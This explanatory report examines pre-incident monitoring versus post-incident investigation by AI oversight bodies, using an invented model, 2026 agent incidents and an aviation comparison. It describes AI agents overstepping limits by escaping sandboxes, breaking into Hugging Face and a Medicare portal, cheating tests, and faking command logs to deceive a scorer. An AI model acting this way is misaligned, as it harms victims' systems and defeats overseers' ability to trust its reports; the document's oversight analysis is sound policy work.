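# Monitoring and information-sharing powers of AI oversight bodies before an incident

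## What investigating, monitoring and sharing information mean

An AI oversight body is a public or publicly mandated organization that examines AI developers, or the systems they build, for safety. Some can give orders, and others can only inspect, test and advise. A government that sets one up has to decide when its work begins. The body can do post-incident investigation, which means finding out what happened and why after an AI system has caused harm or broken through a limit set on it. It can also start earlier with pre-incident monitoring, which means collecting information about models, tests, safeguards and close calls before any incident occurs.

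This became a political question in 2026. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes rival designs that the heads of two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) proposed that summer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. In October about 400 scientists asked for an international body that would work both before and after an incident, setting standards for containing models and keeping a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Australia's government has chosen a similar mixture. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled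 nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* describes a planned law under which developers must report incidents and a new regulator oversees safety controls while models are still in development. The argument is therefore often about how much a body should do before an incident, how much it should do after one, and with what powers.

### One model, from training to incident

Suppose a company trains a model named Heron to write and run software. Heron is invented, and so is everything that happens to it.

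During training, engineers reward Heron for finishing tasks. Over some weeks it finishes more of them by using passwords programmers left in old files, because the reward doesn't penalize this. An oversight body with access to the training logs could learn of this habit now, if somebody thought to look for it. Without that access, the body knows at most that a large training run is under way.

Next, the company's testers give Heron 500 tasks, and in 12 of them it looks for passwords when it gets stuck. The testers record this and the managers decide to accept it. A body that reads the test report learns about the behavior, what the company knew and what it decided. It is hard to get an honest account of those last two once there is a lawsuit. A body that runs its own tests might find a different number of cases.

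Before releasing Heron to the public, the company uses it to work on the company's own code. Outsiders usually see nothing of this internal use. During this work, Heron finds a password to a supplier's server and tries it. The password has expired, so the login fails, and the only trace is a line in a log. An oversight body learns of the attempt if the company volunteers the information, or if the body has someone inside the company with access to the logs.

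After release, the oversight body has many more sources of information, including customer complaints, outside research on the model and its own tests of the product everyone else is using. By then the decisions that shaped Heron are months old. Later, at a firm that supplies hospitals, Heron finds a password that works and deletes two years of order records. Investigators now have a date, a victim and a system to examine, and they can ask for the logs if the company kept them. They will also find the 12 test cases and the expired password in the file.

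### Hazards, near misses and incidents

The incident in Heron's case is the deletion of the records. A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as Heron's habit or the passwords left in old files. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as the attempt with the expired password.

Sources define incidents and hazards differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definitions used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. It defines an AI incident as one that causes actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Anything that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is a hazard, and hazards may be present at any stage of a system's life. *Designing Incident Reporting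 Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead counts near misses as incidents, along with harm events. It also adds a step between hazards and incidents. A hazard is a condition in the system, and it becomes a "situation" once the system meets an outside environment. Under these definitions, Heron's habit was a hazard in the lab and became part of a situation when the company connected the model to a live network.

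The choice of words matters because laws attach duties to them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions. The European Union's "serious incident" requires harm that has already happened. California's "critical safety incident" also covers one kind of event that has not caused harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Heron's expired password falls outside both definitions, and the company could lawfully keep it to itself. Under the OECD wording, if an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) escapes its test environment and damages nothing, the escape counts only as a hazard. It makes more sense to call it an incident, since a safeguard has failed.

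Near misses matter because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. The ratio for AI systems is unknown and will stay unknown for a while. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries track them routinely.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

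The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* most clearly separates the three activities in its title, which people often treat as one. The Forum is an association of frontier developers whose members have signed a voluntary sharing agreement.

Information sharing is a continuing exchange of warnings, findings and lessons among developers, researchers and governments, meant to help them learn and prevent incidents. Heron's makers would be sharing information if, after the tests, they told other companies to check their own models for password hunting. An incident report is a formal notice that a defined event has happened, usually due within a fixed time. It goes only from the company to an authority, which needs it to oversee the industry. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from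 it. It starts once someone has identified the incident, and the company's own teams do most of it, calling in outsiders when needed. For Heron, that means cancelling the passwords and restoring the order records. Investigation is separate from incident response, since a company can stop the damage without finding out why it occurred.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies should report near misses voluntarily. It says that useful signals would be hard to find if a law made companies report every oddity, and that companies would say less in a sharing forum if joining it could trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members would be subject to this duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine American industries, find that near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary, but they accept that it could be compulsory as long as nobody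 is punished for reporting an event that did no harm.

### What a body may do

The table lists the powers an oversight body can hold, roughly from weakest to strongest, and what each might have yielded in Heron's case.

| Power | What the body gains | In Heron's case |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving voluntary reports | Whatever a company or employee chooses to tell | Perhaps the expired password |
| Receiving compulsory reports | Notice of the events that a law defines, by a deadline | The deleted records, if they meet the law's definition |
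| Requesting documents | Records that the body knows enough to ask for | The test report with its 12 cases |
| Testing models | Its own evidence of what a model does | A second count of the password searches |
| Keeping staff on site | A continuing view of training, testing and internal use | The log line, perhaps the next morning |
| Issuing warnings | A way to put its knowledge in front of developers, governments or the public | Advice to check other models for the same habit |
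| Ordering changes | Control over safeguards, release or withdrawal | An instruction to fix the habit before release |

The first five powers let a body gather information. With a warning it passes information to others, and with an order it changes what a company does. A body can hold one of these powers without the rest. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but, as Wei and Heim note, has no regulatory authority. The US government's small center for assessing new AI models has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so the public does not hear about anything its staff still find. By contrast, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* describes a European Commission unit of 37 officials that can seek information and access to models, order safeguards or a withdrawal, and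 impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

Access therefore gives an oversight body less power than the word suggests. A body that finds Heron's habit in testing but is not allowed to warn anyone or delay the release can prevent harm only if the company chooses to act.

### Three lags

Three delays separate an event from an established explanation of it. The detection lag runs from the event to its discovery, the notification lag from discovery to notification of the authority or the victim, and the investigation lag from that notification to the explanation.

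A case from Australia shows investigation, monitoring and information-sharing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August, after looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the detection lag was at most 54 days. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, at least 29 days after discovery. The agency read the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. This explained how the agent could get in, a narrower question than why it did so and why nobody noticed. Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body,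 heard about the event only on 19 September. The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations later in the year, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Only ongoing monitoring of a developer's systems does much to shorten the detection lag. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the access occurred during internal training and evaluation, so a body that examined models only at release would have had no chance to notice it. On-site staff might have noticed it. The law could also require developers to monitor their own training runs more closely. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help until the company discovers something. Closer monitoring has limits too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather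 than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Compulsory reporting can shorten notification delays. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This reason has some merit because an early report may be wrong, and the Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that assume the analysis is already complete. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that the company send a short notice soon after discovery and amend it as it learns more. However, no power over developers would have changed how the agency handled OpenAI's email, which went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports (the count of 84 starts on 18 June, the date in the United States).

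Powers to request documents and test the model help shorten the investigation lag. So does a duty on developers to preserve logs, since investigators cannot reconstruct an agent's actions if the logs are gone. A warning does little for the first victim, but it can shorten the detection lag for the next one, who now knows what to look for.

### The case for each approach

An investigator starts from an incident with a known date and victim, which limits which companies have to open their files and which files they have to open. Developers that have had no incident are left alone, and officials have less room to favor some companies over others. By contrast, De Mooy (2026) complains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that American review of models before release has operated without published criteria or defined timelines. The drawback of investigation is that it begins only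 after the harm has happened. It also depends on somebody reporting the harm. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics.

Monitoring may prevent the harm altogether. An outsider could have caught Heron's habit on at least three occasions before the hospital supplier lost its records. But officials who look at unreleased models and unrepaired security holes must keep much of what they see secret, which makes their work hard for the public to judge. Oversight also costs money. The US center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Monitoring may also discourage candor. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents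 if the law kept the reports out of court, and they note that firms afraid of litigation may write less down. A company that expects its test results to lead to an order or a fine has the same reason to test or record less. Some warnings will also be false alarms. Heron's testers saw 12 password searches in 500 tasks. If the hospital supplier had changed its passwords in time, those searches might never have hurt anyone, and a regulator who had held Heron back because of them would have delayed a useful product without preventing any harm.

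## The Hugging Face break-in and other unauthorized agent actions in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked them to do this. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that test whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software, and the agents went outside the test to look for a way to cheat. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have all published accounts of what followed, so readers can work out who could see what on which day.

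### Six weeks of early signs

OpenAI runs such exercises in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents could still fetch ordinary software packages from an internal server running a product called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the trouble began on May 12, when an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed and left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and started leaving their own. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

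Also on May 26, OpenAI agents in an unrelated run collected login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the web, and used them to create pages on Hugging Face's site under those users' names. This happened 46 days before the July break-in, and OpenAI has found no link between the two.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the package server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the exercise and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop, and it continued until the agents' traffic brought the server down late on July 4. On July 5, responders found an account the agents had created for themselves, along with other signs of an administrator-level takeover, and took the server offline. OpenAI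 told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about the flaw on July 6, rebuilt the server with tighter rules and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Agents were back on the public internet within minutes of midnight on July 8.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI more or less agrees, writing that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the message board or what it meant. So the information reached the people at the company whose job was to respond to it, but went no further.

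OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but it is OpenAI's own estimate, and it doesn't address how staff respond to an alert. On June 27, staff received one and let the test continue. A new rule in the same report addresses this problem more directly. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

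### The break-in and its discovery

On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board the agents had built on the repaired server. Early on July 11, a Saturday, Hugging Face's servers began returning private data to the agents. By the afternoon the agents were running their own commands there. They went from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 production processes and copied four private code repositories.

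Hugging Face's alarm system, which uses language models to sort security signals, detected the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on July 13. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose model the system used. The commercial AI models its analysts first tried had refused to examine the attacker's commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so the team had to switch to an open model on its own machines. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's.

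OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data, and did not yet suspect its agents. On July 19, after the agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure, a security tool flagged strange account activity. That alert, which was unrelated to Hugging Face, led OpenAI to the agents. Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while cleaning up after the attack, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, also dates the recognition that OpenAI's agents were responsible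 to this exchange.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, in a post saying that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That fairly describes the July 19 alert, but the team had discovered a different attack, and OpenAI connected the two only after talking with the victim.

The published dates and counts differ slightly. OpenAI dates the compromise from July 11, while Hugging Face's later forensic timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The two accounts are compatible because Hugging Face also counts the agents' preparations on a rented machine elsewhere that served as their base. The agents did less damage than their access allowed. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with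 the exercises. According to Forlini, a Hugging Face employee told readers of the post-mortem that the agent had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. OpenAI's agents had also used accounts at four other services along the way.

### An outside investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI invited two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

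OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, June 26 to July 13. (Fortune (2026) gives it as July 7 to 13, and nearly all the evidence they read came from those days.) The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI asked for the question of whether the exercise itself had contributed. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cuts they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked cut concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the model that did most of the damage.

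The researchers could talk to staff, and spoke with nine of them in some depth. They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. For the first two visits they had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196, selected by a simple search for any that had interacted with the message board, and they significantly expanded and revised their report. OpenAI behaved well, and the researchers thanked it for that, but only its goodwill kept the public from getting a weaker report based on the first 285 transcripts.

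About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale that month. In a separate analysis of 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the message board before the attack started, over 90% joined in quickly, although they recognized in their written reasoning that the activity was unethical and outside the task.

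Wijk and colleagues, the outside researchers, disagree with Hugging Face and OpenAI about the agents' motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI reached much the same conclusion in its report. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce passing answers but expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them, and that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer in OpenAI's setup actually made no such check. The outside account probably deserves more weight, since it rests on over a thousand transcripts and the researchers had no stake in the answer. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answer key would stop an agent that wants answers, but would do little about one trying to fool its grader.

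On the question that OpenAI added, the exercise does seem to have contributed. Some of its tasks are impossible by accident. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30 to 40%. OpenAI counts 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, that no model has ever solved, and says that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the recorded result of at least one command, which should worry anyone who plans to oversee agents by reading their logs. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious, apparently trials of a method, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people. The researchers could not rule out that they had missed better ones. They had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack.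 They found a number of errors in that analysis and say they might not have noticed if the agents doing it had lied.

Much lay outside the agreed questions:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security compromise went
- how training had produced the behavior, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere
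- whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were any good

OpenAI answers some of this in its own report. For instance, it found that training had rewarded agents for probing systems they should not have probed, and that they did so more often as training continued. The researchers' terms also did not cover checking those statements. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full inquiry into root causes could take weeks or months.

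The terms also excluded an earlier incident, and nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed the exclusion in August. The period under examination began on June 26, when OpenAI says a model first gained administrator access to the package server. An OpenAI agent had got into the Australian Medicare portal about a week earlier. OpenAI's security team had documented that access by August 12, two weeks before both reports came out, but OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention it. The omission need not imply bad faith, because the report is about Hugging Face. Still, the roughly 130 pages published that day include details such as how agents named themselves on a message board, but omit an agent's entry into a government health system.

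The authors write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators again, and that this influenced their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A body with a legal right of entry would not have this concern. Schneier, a security writer, asked in August why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the US computer fraud law. A prosecutor could at least have demanded the files. The public accounts come from the two companies and from people whom one of them let in.

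### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which it disclosed on July 30. In each, a model working in or with the test environment of Irregular, an outside company that runs evaluations for Anthropic, reached the internet and then got into a real organization's production systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs across the three incidents. According to the news site The State of AI, the earliest dated from April, and two of the three organizations hadn't noticed the intrusions.

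The evidence had been in test logs for about three months. Only six of the 141,006 runs contained it, so an inspector who had read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them. Anthropic found them because it knew from OpenAI's case what to search for and then searched every run. Lowenstein Sandler rightly cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, and no one can say how common such incidents are until other developers have made the same search.

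### The lags compared

The table counts the July lags for Hugging Face and OpenAI separately, so the break-in takes up two rows. The Medicare row counts from June 18, the date of the access in the United States, so its first two lags add up to the 84 days before OpenAI emailed the agency. The table also includes a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

| Case | Detection lag | Notification lag | Investigation lag |
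|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server, June 26 | 1 day to an alert, 9 days to recognition of the takeover (July 5) | 1 day, to the software's maker | 51 days, to OpenAI's report (August 26) |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 11, seen from Hugging Face | About 2 days | About 3 days, to the public; law enforcement knew by then | 4 days to learn whose agents they were, 11 days to a technical timeline |
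| The same break-in, seen from OpenAI | 9 days (July 20) | Same day, to Hugging Face | 37 days, to the two reports of August 26 |
| Anthropic's earliest incident, April | Between 82 and 120 days | At most 9 days, to the public | Findings published with the disclosure |
| Medicare portal, June 18 | At most 55 days | At least 29 days, to the agency | 5 days to confirm the flaw |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | – | – |

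The range for Anthropic is based on the published dates. The incident happened sometime in April, and the company found it after July 21 and no later than July 30. Some questions may remain open even where the last column has an entry.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days because the intruder set off alarms while moving through its servers. In the cases that took longer to detect, the victim saw nothing unusual, and nobody found the activity until someone reviewed old records.

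### Which powers would have helped

What follows is inference, since nobody can rerun the summer with a different law in place.

The best chance to prevent the Hugging Face break-in came between July 5 and July 11. By July 5 OpenAI knew that agents under test had seized a server outside their exercise, an unusually clear near miss. Two days later the tests were running again. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses immediately, an oversight body would have had six days to ask whether the tests should be running. That might not have been enough, because OpenAI had patched the server and thought the problem was solved, and a body without its own expertise would probably have accepted that. The power to delay the restart until an outsider had tested the repair looks more useful than the report alone.

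Outside staff on site could have learned of the June 27 alert as it happened. It is hard to say whether they would have judged it differently from OpenAI's responders. The exercise involves attacking software, so an agent scanning a network can appear to be carrying out its assigned task. Outside staff would have had a modest advantage, since they have less reason to protect the test schedule. Testing models before release would have helped very little, because the model behind most of the attack was never going to be released.

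After the attack, the slow step was linking it to OpenAI's agents. From July 16, Hugging Face could describe the attacker but not name it, and OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. A body that received Hugging Face's report and could question every frontier developer that day might have saved most of the four days until July 20, during which the agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. Law enforcement had the report and may have had the means to question developers, but in late July Forlini could not establish whether or when the FBI had heard of the case.

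A warning prompted Anthropic to search for its incidents, and that warning could have come sooner. If OpenAI had told other developers on July 6 what it told JFrog, and added that agents had found the flaw during a cyber test, Anthropic might have started its search two weeks earlier. Two weeks is a small part of the three-month lag. A rule requiring developers to search their own test records at regular intervals for a list of known kinds of misconduct would probably have cut the lag by more. It would also cover victims who don't know they are victims and so can't report anything.

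In the Medicare case, closer monitoring might have shortened the detection lag, but a deadline for notifying victims would have made the clearest difference of any power in any of these cases, because OpenAI already had the facts during the 29 days between documentation and the email. An investigator entitled to see everything OpenAI found when it looked back through old runs, not only the material on Hugging Face, could also have found the Medicare entry in August. The Philadelphia tip is a harder case because a police department has little chance of tracing a false tip to an AI agent unaided. An outside body would have depended on the records of whoever was running the agent.

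An outside monitor would almost certainly have been useless during the attack itself. The agents needed less than 13 hours on a weekend to get from one process to administrator-level access. An official with a live view of OpenAI's systems would have had to be on duty, pick out the right few hundred agents from the tens of thousands running, understand what they were doing and find someone with the authority to stop them. Only an automatic stop inside OpenAI or an alarm at the victim's end could have responded that quickly, and only Hugging Face had a working one that weekend.

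## Aviation: accident investigators alongside a monitoring system

OpenAI invited the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in and set limits on their work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates plane crashes in the United States, doesn't need an invitation. It has a legal right to the wreckage, the recordings and the company's files, and it publishes its finding on the probable cause. Proposals for AI investigators often follow this example. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, looked at investigative boards in transport before recommending an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents, and a US bill would set up a board of that kind.

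But the comparison leaves out much of what US aviation does. Pilots, airlines and radar stations also constantly supply information about flights that land safely, and organizations other than the NTSB collect it. By January 2025, these organizations had records of thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners near one Washington airport. That month, a helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people.

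### An investigator that cannot give orders

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, licenses pilots and airlines, can fine or ground them, and runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has none of these powers and, unlike the FAA, is not part of the Department of Transportation. It can recommend changes to anyone but can't order them. Wei and Heim see this lack of regulatory authority as an advantage because they think it makes investigations more collaborative. They also think companies take part because doing so gives them access to information about the accident. The NTSB doesn't have to wait for a crash, since its duties include special studies of transport safety (NTSB, 2026).

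Under section 1154 of Title 49 of the US Code, nobody suing for damages over an accident may use any part of the Board's report as evidence. The bar doesn't cover investigators' separate factual reports, so a victim's family can use the recorded altitudes and radio calls, but it has to prove who was at fault with its own experts. A similar split could work for AI. The court would see the agent's logs but not the investigators' opinion about why the agent acted, so engineers could speculate more freely in front of investigators.

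What becomes of a recommendation depends on the recipient. On March 11, 2025, 41 days after the Washington collision, the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of a helicopter route whenever airliners were using certain runways. Three days later the FAA took that part of the route off its charts altogether, which was more than the NTSB had asked for. Two months before the collision, however, the FAA had refused to require more aircraft to carry receivers that show pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, includes a simulation in which such equipment gives the airliner's crew a first alert 59 seconds before impact. The alert they actually got came about 20 seconds before. (The request that the FAA refused grew out of an air-tour collision in Alaska and concerned smaller operators, so granting it would not by itself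 have put a receiver in this airliner.)

The Washington case is also a good argument for keeping the investigator separate from the regulator. The first cause the NTSB names is the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach. If the FAA had been the only investigator, it would have had to judge its own route, controllers and managers. The office that oversees air traffic control is also part of the FAA. Wei and Heim add that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could embarrass them. A former quality-control specialist at the airport's tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad". Some FAA staff would talk to investigators only when they had retired or were about to. An AI regulator that reads a developer's test results and allows a release will have the same conflict of interest if the model later does harm.

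### Confidential reports to NASA

The FAA started a voluntary reporting program in 1975 and handed it to NASA, which runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System and has no power to punish pilots. The FAA realized that people would not trust a program run by the agency that could suspend their licenses, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

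According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics, can submit a report online or on paper. NASA staff first screen each report. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, both with names attached. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they remove the names and promptly alert the FAA and others who could act on it.

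The reporter's name and contact details are on a separate strip of the form, and NASA can use them to call the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved and, according to NASA, the companies too. The analysts are former controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, but NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. Their findings go into alerts, bulletins, a newsletter and a public database, although under 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

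The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the report and not to use it in any enforcement action. The FAA may also learn of the violation from some other source, such as radar. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their license if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person is unqualified
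- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the day they should have noticed it

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and now generally receives more than 10,000. NASA has issued over 8,150 safety alerts based on these reports. The growth is weaker evidence of candor than it looks, because filing is free and the receipt can save a pilot's license. Some people presumably file to protect themselves, but they still have to describe a mistake, and the FAA would otherwise never have heard of many of these mistakes.

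### Pooled data from airlines

NASA's system depends on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. A second program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), can detect problems that nobody reported. The FAA supports it, and by 2024 more than 250 organizations were participating, including 45 airlines.

Airlines contribute data from the recorders on their aircraft, covering over 32 million flights so far, along with reports that employees have made to their company. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials reviews each employee report and rejects any that involve gross negligence, apparent crime, drugs or alcohol, or deliberate falsification. The employer can't use an accepted report as grounds for discipline, and the public can't obtain it.

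The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, removes identifying information from this material. It combines the data with other sources, such as the FAA's radar records, and shows participants the results on dashboards. An airline can compare itself with the rest of the industry but can't look up a particular incident at a competitor. PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner in the Washington collision, told the NTSB that its data took three to six months to appear.

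The NTSB sees very little of the data in ASIAS. Under a 2012 agreement, it may ask only for information related to specific US airline accidents. The board that runs ASIAS has to approve each request, and the NTSB needs its approval again before publishing anything. Airlines presumably share more because of these terms, but the terms also prevent the NTSB from searching the country's best collection of warning signs until after an accident.

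### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a published helicopter route. PSA flight 5342 was approaching across the river to land on runway 33 at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The route had an altitude limit of 200 feet but no defined sides. A helicopter at that height over the eastern bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach, and closer still if it flew further out over the water. The Black Hawk was above the limit when the two aircraft collided, and everyone on both died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

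Afterwards the NTSB asked for data on earlier close encounters. ASIAS analysts reviewed 944,179 commercial flight operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They found 15,214 cases, about 390 a month, in which an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of those cases, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In March 2025 the trade news site FlightGlobal quoted the NTSB's chair as saying the data came from a voluntary reporting system, but the final report attributes these counts to radar.

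The figure of 15,214 is not a count of near misses in the ordinary sense, because radar can't show whether a helicopter pilot had the airliner in sight and was keeping clear of it, which controllers routinely allowed. There was also no agreed definition of "too close." Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports that the first estimates conflicted with later ones, and that the NTSB had to form a special group to establish who had known what.

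| Organization | What it could see before the collision | What it made of it |
|---|---|---|
| FAA air traffic control | Radar, controllers' reports, automated risk flags, ASIAS | Did not identify the risk |
| ASIAS | Airline data, employee reports, radar | Noticed some risk near two bridges, but did not actively monitor the radar encounters |
| PSA Airlines | Its own reports and flight data, ASIAS summaries | Found no heightened risk of collision with helicopters |
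| US Army | Its own near-miss reports, none from near the airport | Had no hazards on file for the route |
| Controllers in the airport tower | The traffic itself | Proposed moving or closing the route |
| NTSB | Public databases, and controllers' compulsory reports on request | Had no access to the pooled data until the accident |

The FAA had nearly all the information and could have moved the route at any time. Part of the problem was the volume of other reports. In under five years, pilots had filed 16,116 reports about the airport with their airlines, and 85 of them described close calls with helicopters. Controllers had filed 172,518 mandatory reports over eleven years, of which 90, or about one in 1,900, described such close calls.

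The usual warning indicator misleadingly made Reagan look safer than the average airport. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilot to climb or descend when a collision threatens, and analysts compare airports by how often these orders occur. Reagan had 13.9 per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. But the system gives no such orders to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, and the runway 33 approach crossed Route 4 lower than that. A milder alert still works at that height, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport weren't set up to record it.

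The FAA also had software that automatically flagged risky encounters, including 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed these mostly checked for broken rules and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years.

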